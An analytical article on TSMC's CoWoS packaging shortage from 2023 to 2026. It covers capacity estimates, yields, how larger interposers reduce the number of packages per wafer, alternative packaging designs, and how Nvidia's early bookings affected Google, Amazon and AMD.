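After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, AI companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 GPU and the older A100, both of which need CoWoS. At TSMC's shareholder meeting in June 2023, then-chairman Mark Liu outlined plans to add 1,000 to 2,000 wafers a month, TechPowerUp reported. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Adds Advanced Packaging Capacity to Meet Nvidia Demands* relayed a DIGITIMES report that TSMC had promised Nvidia 10,000 extra CoWoS wafers that year. Nvidia's interposers were about two reticles in size at the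 time, and roughly thirty fit on a wafer, so the extra wafers would have been enough for about 300,000 GPUs before losses.

On TSMC's earnings call of 20 July 2023, Wei, then chief executive, told analysts that the company could make enough wafers for AI chips but could not fully meet demand for CoWoS (TSMC, 2023). He expected the shortage to ease somewhat towards the end of 2024. TSMC planned to double its CoWoS capacity that year.

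TSMC had reasons to be careful. AI brought in only about 6% of its revenue, and it expected total revenue to fall by about 10% that year. Morgan Stanley's Charlie Chan recalled that packaging's profit margin was below TSMC's average. He also called customers' bookings an "arms race", a phrase TrendForce used in a title almost three years later. When he asked how TSMC could tell whether the demand was real, Liu replied that TSMC could not extrapolate from a short-term frenzy and could not predict whether demand would continue or flatten out in 2024.

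By September, TSMC was meeting about 80% of its customers' needs, according to Liu, who said relief would take a year and a half, until spring 2025. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years* (2023) reported that he blamed a sudden tripling of demand for CoWoS. TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC’s Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023) cited a Taiwanese newspaper's estimate that supply was more than 20% short, which is close to Liu's figure.

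### Estimates, forecasts and results

The capacity figures below are all outside estimates. Brown (2026), in *TSMC Supply Tighter than Demand at the Leading Edge*, gives the first and fifth without saying who estimated them.

| Period | Wafers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 10,000 | Brown, May 2026 |
| End of 2023 | 12,000 | TrendForce forecast, June 2023 |
| End of 2023 | About 16,000 | Calculated from TrendForce's growth forecast, spring 2024 |
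| End of 2024 | Nearly 40,000 | TrendForce forecast, spring 2024 |
| 2025 | Nearly 70,000 | Brown, May 2026 |
| December 2025 | 75,000–80,000 | Industry estimates in Commercial Times |

The last estimate comes from the newspaper's report, as relayed by TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked* (2025). It does not necessarily contradict Brown's lower figure, which is for monthly output at an unspecified time in 2025, because output during a period of rapid growth is lower than capacity at the end of it. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports that Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, said in August 2026 that capacity had nearly doubled in each of the past three years. This also fits the overall rise, since three full doublings would take 10,000 wafers to 80,000.

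TrendForce's forecasting record is mixed. In June 2023, its *Major CSPs Aggressively Constructing AI Servers and Boosting Demand for AI Chips* (2023) forecast that advanced packaging capacity would grow by 30% to 40% in 2024 if equipment was ready. Starting from TrendForce's estimate of 12,000 CoWoS wafers a month, that growth would have brought capacity to at most about 17,000 a month by the end of 2024. A month later TSMC announced that it would double capacity, and by the following spring TrendForce was forecasting growth of 150%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the first forecast covered advanced packaging in general, but TrendForce clearly did not foresee how fast TSMC would expand. It also estimated that CoWoS demand had risen almost 50% since the start of 2023, whereas Liu soon said it had tripled.

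TrendForce's spring 2024 forecast was much better. The company expected capacity to nearly double again in 2025, to just under 80,000 wafers a month, and the newspaper's December 2025 estimate was 75,000 to 80,000. The match suggests the forecast was accurate but doesn't prove it, since TrendForce and the newspaper may have relied on some of the same suppliers. DIGITIMES's research arm was more cautious in August 2024, forecasting average growth of more than 50% a year from 2023 to 2028. From a base of 16,000, growth of exactly 50% a year would give about 36,000 at the end of 2025, less than half the later estimate.

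TSMC probably more than doubled its capacity in 2024, as it had promised, but it underestimated demand, and its date for relief kept moving. In July 2023 Wei pointed to the end of 2024, and that September Liu pointed to spring 2025. In July 2024 Wei expected supply to stay very tight, probably through 2025, and hoped for some easing in 2026, according to Constellation Research's *TSMC's Q2*. Each time, they expected relief in about a year and a half. TrendForce's April 2026 forecast of slight easing by 2027 follows similar forecasts that predicted relief too early, although by then TSMC was adding far more capacity each year.

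### Why seven times the capacity was not enough

Most of the new capacity arrived in 2024 and 2025, after the first rush of demand. If capacity rose steadily from 10,000 wafers a month at the end of 2022 to 16,000 at the end of 2023, it averaged 13,000 over 2023, only 30% above the starting rate.

If TSMC was meeting 80% of demand in September 2023 with about 12,000 wafers a month, full demand was about 15,000. TSMC had probably reached that level by the end of the year, but the shortage continued because AI companies kept raising their orders. In October 2024 TSMC said it would double capacity in 2024 and again in 2025 and still fall short, as TechPowerUp reported. By December 2025, orders from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and the chip designer MediaTek had filled both the CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L lines.

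The increase was also smaller in finished chips than in wafers, because newer accelerators have bigger interposers and fewer fit on each wafer. The move to CoWoS-L was another difficulty, since lines for silicon interposers could not simply switch to moulded ones. In late 2025 TSMC was putting most of its expansion into CoWoS-L and adding CoWoS-S capacity by moving equipment between lines.

More money could not get new factories running quickly either. In July 2023 TSMC announced an advanced packaging plant in Tongluo, Taiwan, at a cost of about US$2.9 billion. It planned to finish construction at the end of 2026 and start mass production in the second or third quarter of 2027, too late to relieve the shortage that prompted the plant. To expand faster, TSMC had to install packaging equipment in buildings it already had or could buy. In July 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at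 least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) put the wait for that equipment at seven to nine months or more.

TSMC devoted only part of its budget to the packaging shortage. Its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said in January 2024 that the company would continue to expand its advanced processes. TrendForce News put that year's spending on packaging, testing, masks and related areas at about 10% of the total, or roughly $3 billion. This was a large sum for packaging but small compared with what TSMC spent on making wafers.

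### What yields above 98% imply

In May 2026, Yuan Li-pen, TSMC's vice president for business development, said that yields on the company's 5.5-reticle CoWoS packages, the largest it was making, exceeded 98% (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). In August, Jun He said that yields were consistently above 98% across several customers' products and as high as 99% for some.

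With yields at 98%, TSMC could raise output by only about 2% even if it eliminated every failure. Relieving the shortage therefore requires more lines, along with the equipment, substrates and other materials they need. Wang (2026) reported from the July earnings call, in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, that capacity was still short two months after Yuan's statement. In August, Jun He named memory and substrates as major bottlenecks.

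The figure comes from TSMC, which was promoting its packaging when Intel's rival EMIB-T method had a reported yield of about 90%. It probably counts only losses during packaging, because defective processor dies fail their tests before assembly. It also describes production in 2026, and CoWoS-L yields may have been lower when that version was new in 2024. If so, failed packages would have made the shortage worse.

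Still, a yield this high is hard to achieve. Moving from 90% to 98% means cutting failures from ten in a hundred to two. In comments on EMIB-T reported by TrendForce, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo considered that improvement far harder than getting from the start of a project to 90%.

Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research was less favourable about CoWoS in August, citing its "yield risk, capacity constraints and high scrap costs" (Patterson, 2026, *TSMC’s HBM-Packaging Yield Issues Help Intel, Analysts Say*). Scrap costs can be high even at a 98% yield. If TSMC starts a million packages at that rate, about 20,000 fail, and each failure can destroy a full set of processor dies and HBM. Those losses are expensive for whoever pays for the parts, but they account for very little of the shortage.

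## Why larger chips use up new capacity

New packaging lines let TSMC process more wafers, but fewer packages fit on each wafer as the packages get larger. TrendForce wrote in April that the wafer and packaging capacity used per chip was "increasing exponentially". That is close to true for the largest packages TSMC plans to make by 2028, but it is an exaggeration for the accelerators on sale in 2026, especially for their processor silicon.

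### The reticle limit

A lithography machine projects the pattern on a mask, also called a reticle, onto the wafer at a quarter of its size. The largest usable pattern on a standard mask is 104 by 132 millimetres, so one exposure covers at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. The machine repeats the exposure across the wafer. A larger die would require joining neighbouring exposures, as TSMC does for large silicon interposers. A processor's wires are much finer than an interposer's, so designers nearly always keep each die within one exposure.

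Nvidia was close to the limit on die size in 2020, when the A100's die measured 826 square millimetres. The H100's die, two years later, was slightly smaller at 814. To add much more silicon, Nvidia had to put several dies in one package. Blackwell has two, connected by a link fast enough for software to treat them as a single GPU.

Splitting the processor also saves silicon, because the packager can leave out dies that fail their tests. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 20% of 16-square-centimetre dies would work (e^−1.6), compared with about 45% of dies half that size.

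The drawback is that the interposer must be larger to hold both dies and the extra memory that supplies them with data. An HBM stack covers roughly 110 square millimetres, so eight stacks take up about as much room as another full-sized die. Together with the two processor dies, they cover about 2.9 reticles, excluding the gaps between parts. In 2024 the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo put Blackwell's package at 3.3 reticles and expected Rubin's to be about four.

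The limit on die size may get tighter. The newest lithography machines, called high-NA, print finer patterns but expose only half the area at once, as Wei noted on TSMC's July call. That would cap a die at about 429 square millimetres and force designers to join more dies together. TSMC plans to start using these machines in 2030 and to introduce 12-inch masks in 2031, according to 张's account of the October call. The larger masks could restore the full exposure area.

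### How many packages fit on a wafer

Counting how many interposers fit on a wafer shows how quickly output falls as they get larger. Suppose the interposers are square and lie in straight rows, the outer 3 millimetres of the wafer are unusable, and cutting them apart takes up no space. Each row can shift sideways to fit as many interposers as possible.

| Interposer size | Area (square mm) | Side (mm) | Packages per wafer | Share of wafer used |
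|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 reticles | 2,831 | 53 | 17 | 68% |
| 5.5 reticles | 4,719 | 69 | 10 | 67% |
| 9.5 reticles | 8,151 | 90 | 5 | 58% |
| 14 reticles | 12,012 | 110 | 3 | 51% |

From the top row to the bottom, the area of a package rises 4.2 times, but output falls nearly sixfold because large squares fit poorly into a circle. The usable part of the wafer is 294 millimetres across. Two 14-reticle squares side by side take up 219 millimetres, which leaves too little room for a third beside them. One more fits above them, and almost half of the wafer is wasted around the edges.

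Above about 15 reticles, the count drops to two. TSMC may reach that size in 2029. Chang and Chao reported in May that the company planned a 14-reticle package with 20 HBM stacks for 2028 and a larger one with 24 stacks for the following year.

Nvidia and TSMC don't publish the number of packages they get from a wafer. For the H100, assuming a two-reticle interposer, the method gives 31 packages per wafer, close to the roughly 30 that fitted in 2023. Using Kuo's sizes, it gives 17 for Blackwell and 14 for Rubin. The true figures could differ by one or two because real interposers are often rectangular and need space for the saw.

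Moving from 3.3-reticle to 5.5-reticle packages could more than cancel out a two-thirds increase in TSMC's CoWoS capacity. The low estimate of that capacity in December 2025 was 75,000 wafers a month, and Zeng (2026) reported a target of 125,000. If every wafer carried 3.3-reticle packages, 75,000 wafers would hold about 1.28 million of them. If every wafer carried 5.5-reticle packages, 125,000 wafers would hold 1.25 million.

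This is an extreme case, because TSMC makes packages of many sizes and customers don't all move to a larger one at once. Each larger package would also give them more computing power.

### Exponential or merely steep

The accelerators themselves have grown in steps:

| Accelerator | First shipped | Processor dies | Area of each die (square mm) | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 1 | 826 | 5 |
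| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1 | 814 | 5 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2024 | 2 | Near the limit | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 2 | Near the limit | 8 |
| Google TPU v4 | 2021 | 1 | Under 600 | 4 |
| Google TPU v5p | 2023 | 1 | Not published | 6 |
| Google TPU v6e | 2024 | 1 | Not published | 2 |
| Google TPU v7 | 2025 | 2 | Not published | 8 |

The stack counts for the TPU v5p and v6e are inferred from their memory capacity. Not every new accelerator needs a bigger package. The v6e has so few stacks because Google designed it as a smaller, cheaper chip.

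The amount of processor silicon in each Nvidia GPU doubled between 2020 and 2026, an average increase of 12% a year, but all of the increase came with Blackwell. Rubin doesn't need many more wafers per GPU than Blackwell did, so larger dies contributed little to the surge in demand for 3nm.

The number of memory dies per GPU has grown faster. An H100 with 80 gigabytes has 40, in five stacks of eight, while Rubin has 96, in eight stacks of twelve. TrendForce's claim is easier to defend if it was counting memory wafers too, but a 2.4-fold rise in four years is still only about 24% a year.

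Packaging falls between the two. Nvidia's packages grew from about two reticles in 2022 to about four in 2026, if Kuo's estimate for Rubin was right. By the count above, each package takes up 2.2 times as much of a wafer as in 2022, an increase of about 22% a year.

TSMC plans much faster growth in package size. It scheduled the 5.5-reticle package for 2026, 9.5 reticles for 2027 and 14 for 2028. This adds about four reticles a year, which is closer to linear than exponential growth. But larger squares fit poorly on a wafer, so the number of packages per wafer falls from ten to five to three. A customer who always bought the largest package would use more than three times as much wafer per package in 2028 as in 2026.

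These are the largest sizes TSMC expects to offer, and most customers will use smaller ones. The dates may slip. In October, Wei said that packages of about five reticles were in volume production and that he believed no other company could make them. The 9-reticle and 14-reticle versions were still in development.

### Designs that avoid the problem

The most direct solution is to stop using round wafers for the packaging steps. TSMC's version, CoPoS (Chip on Panel on Substrate), builds the wiring layer on a rectangular panel. *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, June 2026) describes it as a "round-to-square" design meant to overcome limits on cost and capacity. Intel's EMIB also avoids the problem because it embeds small bridges in a rectangular substrate and needs no full interposer.

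Whether a panel holds more packages per unit of area than a wafer depends on the sizes of the panel and the packages. A panel 310 millimetres square, slightly wider than a wafer and with the same 3-millimetre edge, would hold nine packages of 9.5 reticles, compared with five on a wafer. Only part of that gain comes from its 36% larger area. But it would hold just four packages of 14 reticles, because three in a row would be 329 millimetres wide. Per unit of area, that is no improvement on a wafer. A panel of 515 by 510 millimetres, a common size for making substrates, would hold sixteen of these larger packages, compared with about eleven on wafers with the same total area.

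Large panels are also harder to keep flat, and packagers need new machines to handle them. When Citigroup's Laura Chen asked about glass substrates on the July call, Wei replied that most of TSMC's advanced packaging was still CoWoS. He said TSMC was developing a cheaper alternative that needed about another year to mature. CNA's *台積電：正開發其他先進封裝方案 再1年左右成熟才可量產* (2026) reported that volume production would follow. Wei did not name the alternative, but he probably meant CoPoS, which he said in October would help control future costs. If so, customers are unlikely to get much capacity from it before late 2027.

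Replacing the woven, resin-filled core of a package substrate with glass should reduce warping in large packages, because glass is stiffer and can expand at nearly the same rate as silicon. However, glass can crack when drilled or cut. Chen said in a question that TSMC had shown work on glass for CoWoS substrates in Japan in June. Wei said only that TSMC was working with substrate suppliers, so the technology was evidently still in development.

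CoWoP, which SPIL and Nvidia were still developing, omits the substrate, but the circuit board then needs much finer wiring and must stay flat enough to join to the interposer. TrendForce lists CoWoP, CoPoS and vertical stacking as designs that larger chips are encouraging. CoWoP still uses an interposer, and neither it nor a glass substrate increases the number of interposers TSMC can cut from a wafer.

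Stacking dies vertically saves interposer space, since two full-sized dies take up one reticle of interposer instead of two. TSMC's method, SoIC, bonds the copper contacts of one die directly to those of another, without solder bumps. The connections can be less than 10 micrometres apart, compared with 30 to 60 for the microbumps in CoWoS. But the dies still need as much silicon as they would side by side, so stacking does little to ease the wafer shortage unless the lower die can use an older process. It also makes cooling harder, because heat from the lower die usually has to escape through the upper one.

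SoIC was the only one of these four designs in volume production by late 2026. AMD had used it since 2023 in its MI300 accelerators, where the stacks sit on a CoWoS interposer. Most other AI accelerators still placed their processor dies side by side. TrendForce's client report describes SoIC as preparing for "takeoff", which is reasonable because the technology worked but most customers had not yet adopted it.

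### Why computing power still grows

The supply of computing power has kept growing even though each wafer yields fewer packages. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published an estimate by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You in its *Data Insights* series on 29 October 2026. They estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

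Growth in computing power depends on the number of wafers, the number of packages on each wafer and the computing power of each package. TSMC's CoWoS capacity nearly doubled in each of the three years to 2026. The number of packages per wafer falls by about 26% a year if it goes from 31 for the H100 to 17 for Blackwell over two years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per chip in leading AI supercomputers had grown by a factor of 1.6 a year. Multiplying these rates (2 × 0.74 × 1.6) gives growth by a factor of about 2.4 a year, close to Epoch's estimate.

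The match is partly luck, because the figures cover different periods and different sets of chips. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that it works out Nvidia's chip numbers from the company's revenue and prices, so its estimate doesn't depend on guesses about packaging capacity. The results are uncertain because Nvidia doesn't consistently report sales by type of chip. For example, Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, with a range of 676,000 to 930,000.

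The gain in computing power from each new chip generation varies a lot. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* measures computing power in H100-equivalents, based on the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can perform each second. In Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, an A100 counts as about 0.32 of an H100. The H100 therefore has roughly three times the computing power of the A100, with a die of almost the same size and the same number of memory stacks. Nvidia achieved this with a denser process, better circuits and an increase in power consumption from 400 to 700 watts.

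That change caused much of the growth in 2023. Epoch's figures imply that Nvidia sold about 2.7 times as many AI chips in the fourth quarter of 2023 as a year earlier, and that the average chip was 2.2 times as powerful. The total computing power of the chips sold rose almost sixfold, while package size hardly increased.

Blackwell was a much smaller improvement per wafer. According to Nvidia's specifications, it has roughly 2.3 to 2.5 times the 8-bit computing power of an H100, but by the count above only 17 fit on a wafer, compared with 31 H100s. A wafer of Blackwells therefore provides only about 25% to 40% more computing power than a wafer of H100s. After 2023, growth had to come mainly from processing more wafers, which may be one reason it slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate, to 2.5-fold a year.

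Google's TPU shipments have grown in both number and average computing power. Epoch estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google design and supply the chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their total computing power doubled because a larger share were also powerful models, which made the average TPU about 20% more powerful.

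Larger packages also have some benefits for customers that a count of 8-bit calculations doesn't measure. In November, Epoch estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Running an agent depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, so the additional HBM in newer packages probably explains part of the difference.

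Rubin could bring a larger gain per wafer than Blackwell did. In 2025 Nvidia advertised a Rubin system with 3.3 times the 8-bit computing power of the Blackwell Ultra system it would replace, using the same number of GPU packages. If 14 Rubins fit on a wafer instead of 17 Blackwells, each wafer would still provide about 2.7 times as much computing power. Epoch's October estimate did not include this gain, because Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

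## How Nvidia's early bookings left others short

When TSMC cannot make enough for everyone, a company's output depends on how much capacity it reserved and how early. TrendForce wrote in April that Nvidia had booked large volumes before most others, while Google and other large technology companies secured critical components late. Nvidia's filings support the claim about its early bookings. The claim that the other companies were late is plausible but rests mostly on analysts' estimates, and the evidence is clearer for Amazon than for Google.

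### How a buyer reserves capacity

A reservation usually begins as a forecast. Customers tell TSMC two or three years ahead roughly what they will need, and TSMC uses the forecasts to decide how many production lines to build. Customers can change their plans at little cost early on, but their obligations become firmer as production approaches.

In its filing for the quarter ended 26 July 2026, Nvidia describes agreements that let suppliers buy parts in advance under criteria Nvidia sets. Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of these agreements until it places firm orders, but changes may cost it money. Its reported commitments are therefore firmer than forecasts but not always as binding as orders.

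Nvidia also pays some suppliers up front. *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a summary of an earlier filing, lists $3.5 billion in prepaid supply and capacity agreements. A prepayment helps the supplier pay for new equipment, and it shows the customer's intent to buy more reliably than a forecast does.

Long-term agreements can reserve capacity that does not exist yet. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of package substrates, would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Production on the new capacity should begin in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus aims to have all of it in place by the third quarter of 2028. A competitor that needs substrates in 2028 will have to find them elsewhere or persuade a manufacturer to build another line.

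A buyer that reserves too much may have to pay for parts it cannot use. This happened to Nvidia in early 2025, when the US government began requiring export licences for the H20, a GPU Nvidia had designed for China. According to a summary by Game Industry Library, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase obligations, and by October it had earned only about $50 million from H20s sold under licence. The charge was about 10% of Nvidia's revenue for that quarter, and a smaller company might not have survived the loss.

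Ordinary mistakes have cost Nvidia much less. In the six months to July 2026 it recorded $501 million for purchase obligations beyond its needs, less than 1% of its revenue. Nvidia also passes some of the risk on to its customers, who paid it $15.6 billion in advance during those six months, about twice as much as a year earlier.

### Nvidia's commitments, quarter by quarter

Nvidia reports the total value of the supply and capacity it has agreed to buy. The October 2025 figure comes from the summary of that quarter's filing. The July 2025 figure is calculated from it, using the growth since July given in a list of takeaways from Nvidia's earnings call, reposted by the blog climateerinvest (2025). The January figure is from Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, and the next two are from its July 2026 filing. The last is from Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates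 $20 billion* (2026), and Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* gives the same number.

| End of quarter | Supply and capacity commitments | Increase over the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About $31 billion | – |
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | 63% |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | 89% |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | 25% |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | 134% |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | 40% |

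Nvidia's commitments grew much faster than its revenue over this period. In October 2025 they were slightly less than one quarter's revenue, which was $57 billion according to *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). A year later they were more than three times quarterly revenue, which Nvidia said had reached $115.8 billion.

Nvidia's commitments almost quadrupled in the nine months to the end of its April quarter, four days before TrendForce published its release. TrendForce was therefore right that the company had been booking heavily, but the largest increase came later, between April and July.

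Jon Peddie Research reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the increase was mainly for memory, so it is weak evidence about TSMC. Nvidia does not publish separate figures for 3nm wafers or CoWoS. Higher prices can also raise the total even if Nvidia secures no more parts, and memory prices were rising sharply in 2026.

The filing is more useful for showing how far ahead Nvidia buys. Of the $279 billion, $92 billion fell due by January 2027, $87 billion in the following year, $88 billion in the year after that, and $12 billion later. Nvidia had committed about as much money for 2028 as for 2027, well before most of the products involved had gone on sale.

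Nvidia evidently turned much of the capacity it reserved into products that customers bought, and it does not seem to have been hoarding finished chips. Its inventory rose from $21.4 billion to $31.6 billion between January and July 2026, but its quarterly revenue grew by 70% between January and October.

### Who gets the packaging

The best-known estimate of Nvidia's share of CoWoS comes from DIGITIMES. *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, by Zuhair, cites its estimate that Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's CoWoS output, followed by Broadcom and AMD.

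Morgan Stanley later published estimates for each main customer, which the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported in *谁在抢CoWoS？*. They count wafers over a whole year:

| Customer | 2026 | Share | 2027 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780,000 | 56% | About 1,200,000 | 45% |
| Broadcom | 300,000 | 22% | 484,000 | 18% |
| AMD | 130,000 | 9% | 530,000 | 20% |
| Amazon (AWS) | 88,000 | 6% | 126,000 | 5% |
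| MediaTek | 40,000 | 3% | 180,000 | 7% |
| Marvell, GUC, Xilinx and Cisco | 46,000 | 3% | 140,000 | 5% |
| All main customers | 1,384,000 | | 2,682,000 | |

These are estimates of demand, so customers may receive less. They also include CoWoS-type packaging by other companies. Morgan Stanley's figure for Nvidia is close to DIGITIMES's, although the two may share sources among TSMC's suppliers.

The DIGITIMES figure can be checked against TSMC's capacity, which was an estimated 75,000 to 80,000 CoWoS wafers a month in December 2025. In September 2026 Morgan Stanley estimated 2026 capacity at 130,000 a month, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ. If TSMC adds capacity steadily and reaches that rate at year-end, it could process about 1.25 million wafers over the year. Nvidia's 800,000 to 850,000 would be 64% to 68% of that total.

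TSMC did not have capacity for 130,000 wafers a month for most of the year, so multiplying that figure by twelve overstates its annual capacity, at 1.56 million wafers, and understates Nvidia's share, at 51% to 54%. Nvidia's share is more than half either way. Its share of TSMC's lines may be lower than two-thirds, because Amkor and SPIL also do some of Nvidia's packaging.

Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia's share of CoWoS to fall in 2027. In August, Yang reported in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (2026) that the bank expected AI agents to increase demand for processors and therefore AMD's use of CoWoS. The main product is Venice, AMD's next server processor. In June, the bank had forecast 6.75 million Venice chips and 5.75 million of Nvidia's Vera for 2027, according to TechNews' *大摩預估 AMD Venice 出貨量將超車輝達 Vera，台積電成最大贏家* (2026).

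AMD's gain threatens Nvidia's place at TSMC less than the table suggests. Morgan Stanley expected Venice to use 270,000 wafers in 2027, up from 50,000, with most of them going to packaging contractors. If AMD's totals include these wafers, Venice accounts for 220,000 of AMD's 400,000 additional wafers. Without Venice, AMD's share rises from 6% to about 11%, and Nvidia's falls from 58% to 50%.

Nvidia would also use more wafers than before. Its share would fall only because total demand would nearly double for the second year running, according to Morgan Stanley's forecast. The bank put total demand at 689,000 wafers in 2025, the Chinese news site ifeng reported.

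### The claim about Google

TrendForce did not name the components Google lacked, so outsiders can test its claim only indirectly. Google is missing from Morgan Stanley's list because Broadcom and MediaTek arrange production of its TPUs. Broadcom handles the TPU v7 and one version of the v8, and MediaTek handles another version of the v8. Broadcom's total also includes its network switch chips, so Google's share is hard to isolate.

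A supplier quoted by Wallstreetcn attributed MediaTek's demand mainly to the TPU v8t and expected shipments of about 3.6 million chips. At 180,000 wafers, that is 20 chips per wafer, which is believable for a package slightly smaller than Blackwell's. MediaTek's demand would be four and a half times as high in 2027 as in 2026. This is consistent with TrendForce's account of a buyer whose large orders came late, but also with a new chip reaching full production on schedule.

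Nvidia was probably a bigger obstacle to Google in packaging than in 3nm wafers. The investment bank UBS estimated that Nvidia would use 10% of TSMC's 3nm capacity in 2026, the same as Broadcom, while Apple would use 38%. If so, Google was competing mainly with phone and PC chips for its 3nm wafers that year. For 2027, UBS expected Nvidia to use 30%, Broadcom 16% and Apple 14%.

The shipment data do not show whether a parts shortage limited Google's production either. Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom's TPU shipments jumped 65% in the third quarter, but this may have happened because missing parts had finally arrived or because Google had planned to expand production then. The estimate also does not show whether Google wanted to ship even more. Stronger evidence would be confirmation from Google or one of its suppliers that Google cut its production target because of a parts shortage.

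Other signs suggest that Google wanted more than it could get. Zuhair noted that TPUs were gaining popularity but making enough for outside customers remained a concern. Google has also reportedly ordered Intel's EMIB packaging for its next TPU, although it may have had reasons besides the CoWoS shortage. Both points come from trade reports, which don't identify any TPU that Google delayed for lack of a particular part.

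Amazon's difficulties are better documented. *Morgan Stanley Trims Amazon's 2027 Trainium3 Forecast to 2 Million Chips* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon's chip chief, Peter DeSantis, has named TSMC's manufacturing capacity as a key constraint. In its latest forecast, Morgan Stanley cut its estimate of 2027 Trainium3 supply from 2.38 million chips to 2 million, partly because of competition for 3nm wafers. It also blamed other components and data-centre infrastructure, so Nvidia's bookings at TSMC were only part of the problem.

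The extra 3nm capacity that Chen reported in September may have been less than Amazon wanted. Morgan Stanley still expected Trainium3 supply to grow by about 18% in 2027.

Amazon also still buys from Nvidia. On its August earnings call, Nvidia (2026) announced that AWS would install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. A cloud company that cannot get enough of its own chips may buy more from Nvidia, whose early reservations would then have brought it extra orders as well as securing its supply. Amazon may have wanted those GPUs anyway, because many of its cloud customers write software for Nvidia's chips.

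### Favouritism and first-come booking

C.C. Wei gave a different impression on TSMC's April call, two weeks before TrendForce's release, when he said that although capacity was tight, the company did not "pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". He was explaining TSMC's plans to expand 3nm production and did not say how it divides capacity when orders exceed supply.

Wei and TrendForce could both be right. If TSMC reserves capacity for whoever commits first, it can apply the same rule to every customer and still leave late buyers short.

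How much Nvidia's rivals for capacity receive depends on how TSMC divides its wafers. Using the estimates above, suppose TSMC can process 1.25 million CoWoS wafers in 2026 and customers want 1.384 million. If TSMC cut every order by the same percentage, each customer would get about 90% of what it wanted. If Nvidia had booked 780,000 wafers first and received them all, the other customers would get only a little over three-quarters of what they wanted. Packaging contractors could make up some of the shortfall.

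A large buyer is also more likely to book first. Nvidia can predict its total sales better than a company launching its first accelerator, because one customer's delay matters less when many others are waiting. It also has the money to absorb larger mistakes. In June 2026 it borrowed $25 billion by selling bonds. It did not earmark the money for suppliers, but few chip designers could raise that much.

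Early orders may also increase the total supply. If TSMC builds packaging lines because Nvidia has promised to use them, some of the capacity Nvidia reserves would not otherwise exist, so its rivals have not lost it. Nvidia's bookings hurt others most when TSMC cannot expand, for example because it has run out of cleanroom space or is waiting for machines.

TSMC does make some choices, however, such as how to divide wafers between general-purpose processors and accelerators. DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026) reported in November that TSMC was giving AI accelerators priority on its full CoWoS lines, so orders for server processors were going to contractors.

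Giving priority to a type of chip helps some companies more than others, though that is different from favouring a company. Nvidia, whose main product is accelerators, benefits more than AMD, whose fastest-growing use of CoWoS is for a server processor. A fairer comparison would be between the two companies' server processors, Nvidia's Vera and AMD's Venice. Wei's statement would be harder to defend if TSMC packaged Vera but sent Venice elsewhere, although AMD might have chosen contractors because they offered better terms. Nvidia says Vera Rubin systems and Vera processors use CoWoS, but it does not say which company packages Vera.

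The changing shares give some support to Wei's position. Apple was TSMC's most important customer for years, yet UBS expected Apple's share of 3nm capacity to fall by almost two-thirds in 2027. Part of that fall reflects Apple's move to 2nm, but TSMC also did not reserve the 3nm lines for Apple when AI companies wanted them.

### Why price does not clear the queue

TSMC has not raised its prices enough to drive some buyers away, as happens in many markets during a shortage. Asked about profitability in April, Wei said that TSMC treated customers as partners and did not change its prices dramatically. In July he said that customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold increase and that he did not want to squeeze them out of the market. He was answering a question about wafer prices, but the same reasoning applies to packaging.

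TSMC had room to charge more. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 67.7% that quarter, and Wei joked about being jealous of a memory company's 86%. But a foundry needs the same customers for many years, and very high prices would give them more reason to help Samsung and Intel catch up. Higher prices would not produce more chips quickly either, since TSMC was already ordering equipment as fast as it could.

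In October, TSMC was reportedly considering a smaller increase of up to 20% in CoWoS prices. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* attributes this to a TrendForce report based on supply-chain sources and local media. TSMC had not confirmed it.

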